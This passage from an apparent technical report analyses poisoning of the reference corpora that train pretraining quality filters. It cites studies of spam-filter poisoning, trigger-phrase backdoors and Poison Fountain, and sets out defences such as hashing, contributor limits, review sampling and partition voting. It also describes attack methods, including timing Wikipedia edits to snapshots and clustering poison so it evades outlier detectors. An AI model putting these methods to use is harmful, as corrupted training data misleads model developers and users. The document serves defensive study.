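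A poisoned example should therefore have little influence if it reads like an ordinary web page. An insult pasted into a Wikipedia article resembles many forum posts among the negative examples, so it should have less influence than an invented article in polished encyclopedic prose, which resembles far fewer negatives. This is an inference, since Nait Saada and colleagues did not plant any bad examples. Their test by groups used only one reference corpus, and their classifier works on embeddings, so fastText could respond differently.

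It makes more sense for a defender to review the unusual texts first than to delete them automatically, because they may be the most useful. When Nait Saada and colleagues gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model extra training on the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile, its ARC-Easy accuracy improved, while the same number of tokens from the whole collection didn't help.

The same findings show that even a clean filter can produce a model that predicts the reference corpus badly, so a rise in prediction error on the reference texts is weak evidence of an attack.

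Nait Saada and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which resamples the crawl to match the proportions of the reference corpus. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on the resampled text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. Poisoning should affect the two methods differently. If importance sampling works as intended, an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the reference corpus can raise a topic's share of the training text to about 0.1 percent. With a quality classifier, the topic's share could be much larger or zero, depending on whether the topic clears the cutoff.

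Another of their experiments is relevant to filters that choose their own examples. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the crawl, then used that selection as the reference corpus for a second classifier and kept its top 1 percent. A model trained on the first selection reached 50.1 percent accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 53.8 percent. Some of the gain may come from keeping 1 percent instead of 20, rather than from the second round.

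Even so, the result gives developers a reason to reuse filtered text as a reference corpus. The experiment started from an unaltered reference, so it does not show how a second round of filtering would affect poisoning from the first.

### What happened with spam filters

Researchers have known for a long time that a small number of bad training examples can damage a text filter. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this on SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads. Before a smoothing step, SpamBayes gives each word a score of

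r / (1 + r)

where *r* is the share of spam messages that contain the word divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. This is the same formula that an ideal quality classifier applies to whole pages.

In the broadest attack, the researchers added messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. After 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the training set, it misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it.

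The scores of rare words changed the most. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages contain a certain word and no spam does. If 100 attack messages contain it, its spam score rises from 0 to about 0.91. For a word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages, the same attack raises the score to only about 0.09. Topics that are rare in the crawl are easier to promote for much the same reason.

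The 1 percent figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues point out. By the time attack messages made up 2 percent of the total, they held more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail. SpamBayes counts how many messages a word appears in, regardless of their length. fastText divides by length, so each word in a text that long would have almost no weight, and this attack should do very little to a filter like DCLM's.

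The closer parallel is a more selective attack, which aimed to block one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by training the filter on spam that shared some of that message's words. With 300 attack messages added to a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of the target's words could change the filter's decision on 60 percent of the targets. The experiment used only 20 targets, and the contamination rate was far above 0.1 percent.

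The attack messages also entered the training set as spam, so the closest equivalent for a web filter is tampering with its negative examples. Nelson and colleagues thought that planting messages labelled as legitimate could be more powerful, because it could get spam into the inbox. They didn't test that version, which corresponds to reference poisoning.

They proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how each message affects the filter and leaves out those that do substantial harm. It greatly reduced the damage from the broad attack. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he was probably already doing something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

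Several of the same researchers continued the work in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists more than two dozen attacks on training data, many of them against neural networks. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues found that contaminating about 1 percent of a safety classifier's training data could substantially change its decisions.

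## Deciding how much priority the risk deserves

An attacker may be able to influence a language model without poisoning the reference corpus, by publishing fluent pages that an unaltered filter accepts. If that usually works, a team with limited time should spend it checking the pages that pass its filter. This reasoning largely holds for attackers who want their own text in the training set, but it is much weaker for those who want the filter to favour pages that other people wrote.

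### How often fluent text already passes

Restyling a page has a modest effect on quality filters. In the Wikipedia-style rewriting test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose by 0.3 points, to about half the usual threshold of 3, and the average scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose by a little over 0.4 points. According to the abstract, FineWeb-Edu reversed its decision on about 7 percent of pages, but the body gives 6 percent for FineWeb-Edu, 5 percent for one Nvidia classifier and over 7 percent for the other. By either figure, more than nine in ten of the low-scoring pages still failed after the rewrite.

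Those figures come from rewriting random web pages without changing their information. An attacker who writes a page from scratch can also choose a subject and format that the filter tends to accept, so the figures probably understate what a deliberate attempt could achieve.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested the output of Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners who object to AI can set their servers to send this output to AI crawlers. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. About 70 percent of the text documents in the sample had at least one defect, such as a false claim or broken logic.

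DCLM's classifier scored 42.6 percent of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. Most of the poison reads like technical documentation, which probably resembles the instructions and explanations in DCLM's reference corpus.

Much less of the text, only 0.1 percent, survived the team's reproduction of DCLM's full pipeline. But most of the removals came from a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, and that rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. The low survival rate therefore mostly reflects how documentation is formatted, and it gives little reassurance that the pipeline would remove false text laid out as ordinary prose.

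The team also reproduced the pipelines behind FineWeb and C4, an older filtered crawl, neither of which uses a quality classifier. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0 percent of the Poison Fountain text and 8.7 percent of the raw crawl, while C4's kept 50.8 percent and 15.3 percent. This comparison overstates how well the poison survived relative to ordinary text, because only 28.1 percent of the raw crawl was in English. If nearly all the surviving crawl pages were English, FineWeb's pipeline kept about 31 percent of the English pages and C4's kept about 54 percent. On that basis, FineWeb's rules removed more of the poison than of ordinary English text, and C4's rules removed about the same share of each.

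The same study ran documents from three published poisoning attacks through the filters, along with clean versions of the same documents. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, so the filters hardly distinguished between them.

*Winter Soldier* reports the opposite result, since Nvidia's quality classifier rejected all of its poison. But that poison was easy to reject because it consisted of unrelated words and fragments, which the researchers didn't try to disguise. They had started with random tokens and adjusted them until training on them would push a model towards a secret response. A quality classifier may well stop poison that has to be incoherent to work, but this test can't show that it would stop poison written as readable prose.

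### What an altered reference corpus would add

If an unaltered classifier already accepts a share *a* of the attacker's own pages, altering the reference corpus can multiply the number accepted by at most 1/*a*. For text like Poison Fountain's, *a* is 42.6 percent, so the limit is about 2.3. The attacker could get the same result by publishing two or three times as many pages, which is probably much easier.

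The limit is similar for comments planted on other people's websites. The 0.13 percent chance that Graf and colleagues estimate for Olmo 3 comes from multiplying the shares that get through each stage:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with comments. The others are the shares that survive text extraction, rule-based filtering, language filtering and the quality filter. If an attacker altered the quality filter to accept everything, the last number would become 1, and the chance would rise from 0.13 to 0.28 percent. The earlier stages would still stop nearly all attempts. The researchers simulated the comments on saved pages and tested only one pipeline, so the numbers could be quite different elsewhere.

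The possible gain is larger when the unaltered filter rejects nearly everything. If the filter accepts 1 percent, the gain can be at most a factor of 100. The Winter Soldier poison is an extreme case, because the classifier accepted none of it. But an attacker would presumably have to put similar gibberish into the reference corpus to make a classifier accept such strings, and anyone who read a sample of the corpus would notice it.

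These limits don't apply to pages that other people wrote. In the earlier worst case, 200 poisoned reference texts let in a million pages on one topic for every billion pages kept. An attacker would have to publish more than 2.3 million of their own pages to get a million past a classifier that accepts 42.6 percent, and would also have to get a crawler to collect them and avoid deduplication. Poisoning should shift real classifiers less than in the worst case, but it takes much less effort than publishing that many pages.

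Several defences against planted pages would also miss this attack. In the Poison Fountain study, Zhang and colleagues suggest using public announcements to identify sites that serve poison. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms and flagging pages where new comments appear between crawls. Genuine pages on ordinary sites would pass all these checks.

An attacker who poisons the reference texts gives up control over the content of the promoted pages, because the filter can only promote pages that exist. A genuine page is very unlikely to contain a secret trigger phrase, so reference poisoning adds little to a backdoor attack. It is more useful to someone who wants a model to be trained on more text that covers a certain product or subject, or uses a certain political vocabulary.

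It is unclear how much this would change the finished model. In the 2024 study *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data with conversations that favoured one product over another or repeated a factual error. The bias was still measurable after the further training that turns models into chatbots.

Graf and colleagues found a weaker lasting effect. With the same share of poison, a 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often after pretraining but only 2.6 points more often after instruction tuning, a later stage that trains the model on examples of good answers.

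In both studies, all the poisoned texts on a given comparison supported the same conclusion. Genuine pages on a topic contain conflicting views, so raising that topic to 0.1 percent of the training text should have a weaker effect, though nobody appears to have measured it.

Reference poisoning can also last longer than a planted page, which affects only datasets built from crawls that contain it. An altered classifier affects every crawl that anyone scores with it. If someone had poisoned DCLM's reference corpus before the classifier's release in 2024, they could have influenced what *FLUX* kept from a 2025 crawl.

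### Small numbers of documents

A filter that stops most poisoned documents may still let through enough to harm a model. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

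The researchers put these documents directly into the training data, so the experiment shows what poison can do once it is there. Each document contained hundreds of random tokens, so a quality filter might have rejected it. In a separate test, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, so poison that enters early in training may have less effect on the final model.

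Based on Graf and colleagues' estimate, an attacker would need to try planting comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. If the quality filter accepted everything, that number would fall to about 88,000. But the planted comments averaged about 37 words, while the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

Graf and colleagues also point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used for Olmo 3. They use this figure to argue that comments across the web offer an attacker a larger target. It would be a mistake to use the same figure to dismiss Wikipedia as a reference source. In a filter that takes a third of its positive examples from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia's share of the examples would be about 500 times its share of Dolma 3's documents. (Olmo 3's own classifier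 doesn't use Wikipedia as a reference, so this comparison only illustrates the scale.)

Even so, bad Wikipedia edits may do more harm as training text than as reference text. In the earlier example, 10,000 bad edits put 650 altered articles into a snapshot, but only about ten of them into a reference corpus of 100,000. Ten texts could promote a topic that makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl only if the cutoff were low and the classifier behaved like the ideal one. If the model also trained on the whole snapshot, its training text would include all 650 altered articles, which is more than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, although a short edit adds much less poisoned text than one of those documents.

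Developers also often give Wikipedia extra weight in training (Zhang et al., 2024), so the model might train on the altered articles several times. A team that trains on Wikipedia therefore has good reason to protect its snapshot, even if its quality filter never uses Wikipedia.

### Whether developers will keep using filters

Reference poisoning would stop mattering if developers abandoned quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) suggests that this could eventually make sense. The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and made five filtered versions. Three used a single rule each, one used all of RefinedWeb's rules, and one used the whole DCLM pipeline, which left 2.1 percent of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version and measured how well the models predicted text from three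 other datasets.

For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. Small models did better with some filtering. The amount of data probably explains part of this, because 2.1 percent of the sample is only about 14 million tokens, which a long training run has to repeat many times.

Mohri and colleagues project that training on the unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on its filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The largest sample in their experiments had 10 billion tokens, so the projection extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger. It also compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, which don't include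 a quality classifier, so the crossover for a filter like DCLM's could come earlier or later.

These results are a reason to expect looser filters as computing power grows, but they don't justify ignoring the risk in a pipeline built now. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited. Developers also use quality scores to decide how many copies of a page to include or to choose seeds for synthetic data.

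Dropping the filter wouldn't solve the wider poisoning problem, because all of an attacker's pages would then get into the training data. Large models in Mohri and colleagues' study coped well with added random strings and pages with shuffled words, but the researchers expect that a model trained on enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. They searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. The pages came from before 2023, so this ratio may not hold for a subject that an attacker has since targeted.

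### Ranking the risk in a given pipeline

Most teams should give planted crawl pages a higher priority than reference poisoning, because planted pages have already reached public datasets. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the released FineWeb dataset contains a page from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. These amounts are tiny, but no comparable public record exists of anyone poisoning a reference corpus to change a quality filter.

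Some pipelines are exposed enough to justify reversing that order. Exposure depends mainly on whether outsiders can still add text to the reference corpus, as they can when a team retrains its classifier on fresh texts every few months.

The team should then choose a few narrow topics where slanted coverage would do real harm, such as a medical treatment or an election. For each topic, it can compare the number of poisoned texts needed with the number an attacker could plausibly get into the corpus. The risk is low if the worst-case estimate is 200 texts and an attacker could get in only 20 through the source's open submissions. If one contributor could supply thousands, as happened on Scots Wikipedia, the reference corpus should be one of the team's top priorities.

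The risk also depends on how the pipeline uses the score. *FLUX* keeps a page if either of two classifiers accepts it, so poisoning one would be enough to let a page through. If both had to accept the page, an attacker would have to poison both or rely on the clean one to accept the promoted pages anyway. A classifier deserves more attention if other teams will reuse it or its selections will train the next version, because its mistakes can spread further.

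Finally, the team can write a few hundred fluent but false pages and measure how many the unaltered filter accepts. If the share is high, the team should improve its page checks first, because an attacker with such pages has little need to alter the filter. A low share makes the reference corpus a more attractive target, though it doesn't show that poisoning the corpus would be easy.

The table applies these tests to the kinds of pipeline described earlier. The ratings are judgements.

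| Pipeline | Priority | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's 2024 classifier, run unchanged | Low | Outsiders can't add texts now, though any old poisoning would remain |
| A FineWeb-Edu type of classifier | Low | It has no reference corpus, so false or restyled pages are the larger concern |
| A classifier trained on fixed releases, as in Olmo 3 | Low to medium | The texts no longer change, but members of the public wrote some of them, and scores affect the number of copies |
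| A classifier that learns from its own earlier selections | Medium | Outsiders can publish candidate pages, and errors may carry over between rounds |
| A classifier retrained regularly on new Reddit answers or cited web pages | Medium to high | Each round gives attackers a new chance, and some entries take few votes or one citation |
| A perplexity filter for a small language, trained only on its Wikipedia | High | A few editors may control much of the only source, and there are no negative examples to offset them |

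A team may still reasonably protect the reference corpus before it deals with larger risks, because a few hundred thousand reference texts are far easier to check than billions of crawl pages.

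## Securing the reference texts before training

A team should begin by saving a fixed copy of its reference texts, so that the classifier learns from the same texts the team checks. It can then choose which version of each changing source to use, limit how much any one contributor supplies, flag odd texts, and have people read a sample. Nobody appears to have tested these controls against an attack on a pretraining filter, so estimates of how well they work come from related problems or simple arithmetic.

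### A fixed copy with a record of origin

A reference corpus is small enough to keep in full. At 5 kilobytes each, 200,000 texts take up about a gigabyte. Once a team has its own copy, later edits, deleted posts and expired domains can't change what the classifier learns when the team retrains it. Copyright may stop the team from publishing its copy, but the team can still publish a list of hashes so that others can check their own copies.

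A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one character gives a completely different code, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A matching hash therefore shows that a text hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the text was sound to begin with. If a team had hashed a Croatian Wikipedia snapshot while the far-right group controlled the edition, later checks would have confirmed only that the group's text was unchanged.

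Checking hashes discards a lot of usable data when a team downloads its sources again instead of storing them. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million web images, with a new download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though the changed images that the researchers examined elsewhere had mostly changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Web pages probably match even less often, because their menus, dates and advertisements change constantly. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more data, but an attacker can design a change that still passes the check.

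Hashes help only if they cover the right data and people check them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a large image dataset, released hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't detect changes to the images. For a reference corpus, the team should hash both the original page and the extracted text, since a new version of the extraction tool can change the text. It should also hash the negative examples and the finished classifier, since someone who can replace the classifier file doesn't need to poison the data used to train it.

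If the hashes are stored in the same folder as the texts, an intruder can replace both. Digital signatures make this harder, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends a signed record of changes that people can add to but not rewrite. The main burden is managing the keys, and signatures fail if an insider signs bad data or somebody steals a key.

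For each example, the record of origin should give the source and its version, the article's revision number or the page's address, the contributor's account, the dates of writing and collection, and the hash. It should also show whether the text is a positive or negative example and how the team sampled it. This information makes a bad text much easier to find later, though it doesn't stop one from getting in. When the Zhemao hoax came to light, a team with such a record could have looked up every article the account had worked on, removed them and retrained the classifier within hours, without having to search for the articles by content. Account names are personal data in some places, so the team may prefer to store a code for each contributor.

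### Choosing which version of an article to keep

A fixed copy also preserves any vandalism in the snapshot it came from. To reduce this, Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its snapshots.

One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker then can't predict when the export will reach a given article, and has to keep the bad text in place all day to be sure of getting it in. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours covers about a tenth of the day, so they estimate that random order would protect

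1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 89.5 percent

of articles. The average looks slightly low. By their own figures, about 10 percent of reversions take more than a day, which alone brings the average to at least 2.4 hours, and another 22 percent take between an hour and a day. The true protection is probably somewhat lower. It would also be lower if the attacker used several accounts to put the text back after each reversion.

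This leaves 10.5 percent of articles exposed. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 6.5 percent that the same researchers thought an attacker could poison under the current system, which is a cautious lower bound. An attacker who knew the exact time could poison far more than 6.5 percent, and random order prevents attackers from knowing it.

The other proposal is to hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would let editors revert 90 percent of bad edits rather than 50 percent. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. The delay would barely affect developers, since a quality classifier doesn't need the latest news.

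Neither proposal does much about text that stays up, and the 50 and 90 percent figures don't include it. An export will capture a hoax that lasts for years whenever it reaches the article, and a waiting period helps only if somebody corrects the text before the period ends. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or make gradual changes that look valid to a human reader.

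A developer can act without waiting for Wikimedia to adopt either idea, because Wikipedia keeps a dated history of each article. For each article in the sample, the developer can pick a random moment in the past 90 days and take the version that was live then. An edit that lasted 2.5 hours has about a 0.1 percent chance of being included. One that lasted nine days has a 10 percent chance, and one that has been there for a year is certain to be included.

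The developer can also set a minimum age, for example by using only text that has been in the article for at least a month. The developer needs to measure the age of the text rather than the age of the revision, because a new revision can carry forward a false sentence from years ago, and a bot that fixes a comma makes an old article look freshly edited. A minimum age forces an attacker to keep a change in place for weeks instead of minutes. This may take no effort on a page that nobody reads, so the developer might also require that other established editors have worked on the article since the text appeared. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* uses time more formally, in a defence called temporal aggregation with a provable guarantee.

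Some Wikipedia editions have reviewed versions of articles. German Wikipedia has long shown ordinary readers the latest version that an experienced editor has marked as free of obvious vandalism, while English Wikipedia requires advance review on only a small number of protected pages. Where reviewed versions exist, using them should remove most crude vandalism with little effort. But reviewers usually haven't checked the facts, and a standard snapshot of current articles may contain a newer version than the reviewed one, so the developer has to look up the right revision.

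Wikimedia also offers revert-risk scores, a model's estimates of how likely editors are to revert an edit. A developer can use them to replace a risky revision with an earlier one or send it to a reviewer, though some good edits by newcomers will also look risky. Because the model learned from past reversions, it should be better at spotting edits that editors already catch than careful hoaxes. If one faction controls an edition and reverts other people's corrections, the scores could even rate those corrections as riskier than the faction's own edits. The availability of reviewed versions and revert-risk scores varies by language and has changed over time, so a team should confirm what each edition currently offers before building either into a pipeline.

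Selecting only highly graded articles gives limited protection because an attacker needs to control far fewer of them. About 46,000 English articles, or 0.7 percent, are marked Good or Featured, so controlling 0.1 percent of them would take 46 articles instead of the 6,600 needed across all English articles. More people watch these articles, which may make up for the smaller number, but anyone can look up the list. The selection is also too small for a reference corpus of 100,000 and unlikely to cover the same range of subjects as the rest. Moás and Lopes point out that the grades are meant for Wikipedia's own contributors, that many articles have none, and that other languages use different scales.

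Automatic quality scores could cover the ungraded articles. Moás and Lopes reviewed 149 studies of such scores, most of which predict quality from measurable features or the full text. They left out studies that dealt only with vandalism, controversy or trust, which are separate problems. A careful hoax like Zhemao's could easily get a high quality score.

### Limits on contributors, sites and topics

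In the earlier worst case, 200 texts among 200,000 positives were enough to promote a small topic. If the team accepts at most five texts from any one account, the attacker needs at least 40 accounts. Getting that many may be hard on a site that checks for linked accounts, but easy where anyone can register in a minute. The limit also excludes good text, since a few knowledgeable people often write a large share of a forum's best answers.

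The same rule would have been useful for Scots Wikipedia, where a limit of 100 articles per author would have cut one teenager's contribution from more than 20,000 articles to 100. The team would have had a much smaller reference corpus, which is a drawback, but they would have seen how few independent writers there were. An article with several authors needs a more careful rule, such as counting it towards whoever wrote most of the surviving text.

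For cited pages and pages linked from Reddit, the team should apply the limit to each registered domain name, so that nobody can get around it by creating subdomains. One organisation can still own many domains, as the operators of news-style networks do. Shared text or ownership records can connect some of these domains, but probably not all.

Limits on topics are harder to set. Suppose a topic makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl, and the team allows it no more than twice that share of the positives, or 40 texts in 200,000. Its density ratio then can't exceed 2. An ideal classifier with a cutoff of 10 would reject the topic, but one with a cutoff of 1 would accept it, so the limit only helps if it is lower than the cutoff. The team can't apply a limit that low to every kind of text, because a quality filter works by accepting text that is more common in the reference corpus than in the crawl.

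It makes more sense to set strict limits for a short list of sensitive topics and to look for sudden growth in the others. If a new version of the corpus has 200 texts on an ingredient that had two in the previous version, somebody should find out why, though there may be a good reason, such as a news event. Topic limits don't prevent slant, because an attacker who replaces 20 balanced texts with 20 enthusiastic ones leaves the topic's share unchanged.

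### Checking the parts of a merged dataset

Each source dataset in an instruction collection such as OpenHermes 2.5 needs a separate check. The team should find out who could contribute to the dataset, what the admission rule was, when the contents stopped changing, and whether the copy in the merged file matches the original release. If the team can't trace a dataset, it can drop it or use fewer texts from it.

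This limits the damage even if the team doesn't know how much of a part is bad. In the earlier example, openly submitted texts made up 5 percent of a merged collection and supplied 5,000 of the 200,000 positives, so an attacker could control at most those 5,000. If the team uses only 100 of them, that limit falls to 100, or 0.05 percent of the positives.

This approach loses some text that may help the filter, and it requires an accurate source label for every example. If two parts contain the same text, the team should keep one copy and record both origins, so that text from an open part isn't mistaken for a careful team's work.

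The NSA guidance suggests that organisations strongly consider asking dataset providers to formally certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. A company that sells datasets might agree, but this seems less realistic for a free collection that one developer assembled from other people's work. No provider can certify that its data is free of undiscovered poison.

### Removing outliers

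A program can look for texts that differ from the rest of the reference corpus and either delete them or show them to a reviewer. Typical methods measure how far a text is from its nearest neighbours or how badly a classifier fits it. They run quickly and are fairly good at catching crude attacks, such as strings of random words or a batch of advertisements in a set of science answers.

Outlier detectors do much worse against attackers who expect them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks designed to get past five common kinds of detector. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film-review sentiment classifier from 12 to 29 percent. One technique was to place the poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked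 normal.

The tests used linear classifiers on text, so the result is relevant to fastText, but the tested attacks differed from the example attack in size and aim. In the DCLM recipe, 3 percent of the training set would be 12,000 texts, 60 times as many as in the example attack. The tested attacks also aimed to cause errors in general, whereas promoting a small topic needs fewer texts and changes overall accuracy very little. These differences probably make outlier removal less useful against reference poisoning, since a few plausible texts on one topic are less likely to stand out.

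Some researchers have tried to bound the harm from poisoning rather than detect every attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper bounds on a classifier's loss, a measure of its errors, when a defender removes outliers and then trains normally. Such a bound could reassure a team that its filter won't collapse. It would be little help in judging how the filter treats a small topic, because errors there hardly affect the average loss.

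Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters, has a similar weakness, because each of 200 poisoned texts would, on its own, do hardly any harm that an accuracy test could detect.

Outlier scores can still help a team decide which texts people should read first. But deleting outliers automatically could remove some of the most useful reference texts, as results from Nait Saada and colleagues suggest.

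### How many texts to read

If a share ε of the reference corpus is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* texts includes at least one bad text is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of the reference texts are poisoned, a random sample of 2,995 texts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reading that sample at one minute per text takes about 50 hours, which most teams could manage before each retraining.

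The table gives the sample sizes needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad text. These sizes are sufficient if reviewers recognise every bad text they read. If they recognise only half of the bad texts, they have to read about twice as many texts.

| Contamination rate | Bad texts in 200,000 | Texts to read if reviewers recognise all bad texts | Texts to read if they recognise half |
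|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 200 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01 percent | 20 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

(The formula treats the corpus as very large. For a corpus of 200,000, the figures in the bottom row would be about 7 percent lower.)

Even half may be optimistic. A sample of 2,995 texts would contain about three bad ones on average, and most people who read three favourable answers about a supplement, several hours apart, wouldn't suspect an attack. A reviewer who spent a minute on one of Zhemao's articles would almost certainly have passed it.

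A clean result therefore has limited value. If reviewers never miss a poisoned text, finding none in 2,995 texts gives 95 percent confidence that the contamination rate is below 0.1 percent. That would roughly rule out the 198 poisoned texts an attacker needs for the example topic at a cutoff of 10, but not the 18 needed at a cutoff of 1.

Sampling by topic cluster makes a narrow attack easier to detect. The team uses an embedding model to group similar texts, then reads some from each group. Suppose it makes 1,000 clusters and reads 3,000 texts, three from each. If all 200 bad texts fall into a cluster of 250, the chance of drawing at least one is 99.2 percent, compared with 95 percent for a random sample of the same size. More importantly, the reviewer is likely to see two or three bad texts together, and can then read the rest of the cluster and check whether the bad texts came from the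 same few accounts.

Sampling by cluster has almost no advantage over random sampling when there are only 20 bad texts. If they are in a cluster of 200, reading three texts from that cluster gives a 27 percent chance of finding one, compared with 26 percent for random sampling. To do better, the team has to concentrate on the most suspicious clusters. Reading 30 texts from each of 100 clusters takes the same time and raises the chance to about 96 percent, provided the bad cluster is one of the 100. Good candidates are clusters that have grown since the last version, are far more common in the reference corpus than in the crawl, or depend heavily on a few contributors.

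Cluster sampling also complements outlier detection. Poisoned texts placed close together are more likely to get past a detector that looks for isolated examples, but they are easier to find as a group. Cluster sampling fails if the attacker promotes a style across many subjects, because the texts then end up in many clusters. Part of the reading time is therefore best kept for a purely random sample.

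### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), supports most of the controls above. For web-scale data, it recommends that publishers provide cryptographic hashes and that downloaders check them. It also lists outlier detection and records of where data came from.

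NIST says that standard performance measures can usually detect attacks that damage a model in general, but it calls attacks on chosen targets "notoriously challenging to defend against". It includes attacks on a whole group of inputs in this second category, and these are the closest match to promoting one topic. It also notes that the number of poisoned examples they need grows in proportion to the size of the group. The estimates for broad and narrow topics follow the same pattern.

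The NSA guidance goes into more detail on storing and signing data. It advises checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, signing it on arrival and saving every later change as a new entry. It gives less detail on how to recognise bad text in an open source. It sensibly recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible, but for many languages Wikipedia is the most authoritative large source available.

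Neither NIST's sections on poisoning and supply chains nor the NSA's ten general practices name a quality filter's training data as something to protect. NIST comes close when it lists "data collection and scoring" among the things AI developers depend on. Otherwise it treats filtering as a defence that removes poisoned samples from a training set, and doesn't discuss what happens if somebody has poisoned the filter.

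A team could follow the NSA's advice on signatures and still overlook the reference corpus. The advice covers datasets used in model training, fine-tuning and later steps that affect a model's parameters. The reference corpus directly affects only the parameters of the quality classifier, which a team may consider a data-cleaning tool and leave off its list of models. The simplest fix is to list the classifier as a model, so that the same rules apply to its training data.

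## Building and testing a classifier that tolerates bad examples

Reviewers who read a few thousand reference texts will probably miss some bad ones, so a team should also design its classifier to tolerate them. The team can have several classifiers vote on each page, test how the filter treats particular groups of pages before each release, and plan how to repair the filter if these measures fail.

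### Letting separate classifiers vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that limits how much any one training example can affect the final decision. The defender splits the training set into groups that share no examples, trains a separate classifier on each group, and has the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it can change only one vote.

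A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a group based only on that example. If the group also depended on the number or order of examples, an attacker who inserted one text could push many others into different groups and change many votes.

For an odd number of classifiers and a choice between keeping and discarding a page, the number of groups that an attacker can corrupt without changing the result is

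safe number = (votes for the winning side − votes for the losing side) / 2, rounded down

Suppose a team divides 200,000 positives into 21 groups and, adapting the original method, puts all of a contributor's texts in the same group. Five malicious contributors can then affect at most five votes, however many texts they wrote. If the classifiers would reject a page by 16 votes to 5 without an attack, the safe number is 5. Five attackers could flip five of the 16 rejections, and the page would still be rejected by 11 to 10. A sixth could get it accepted. A decision that is 11 to 10 before any attack has a safe number of 0, and a unanimous one has a safe number of 10, the highest possible with 21 classifiers.

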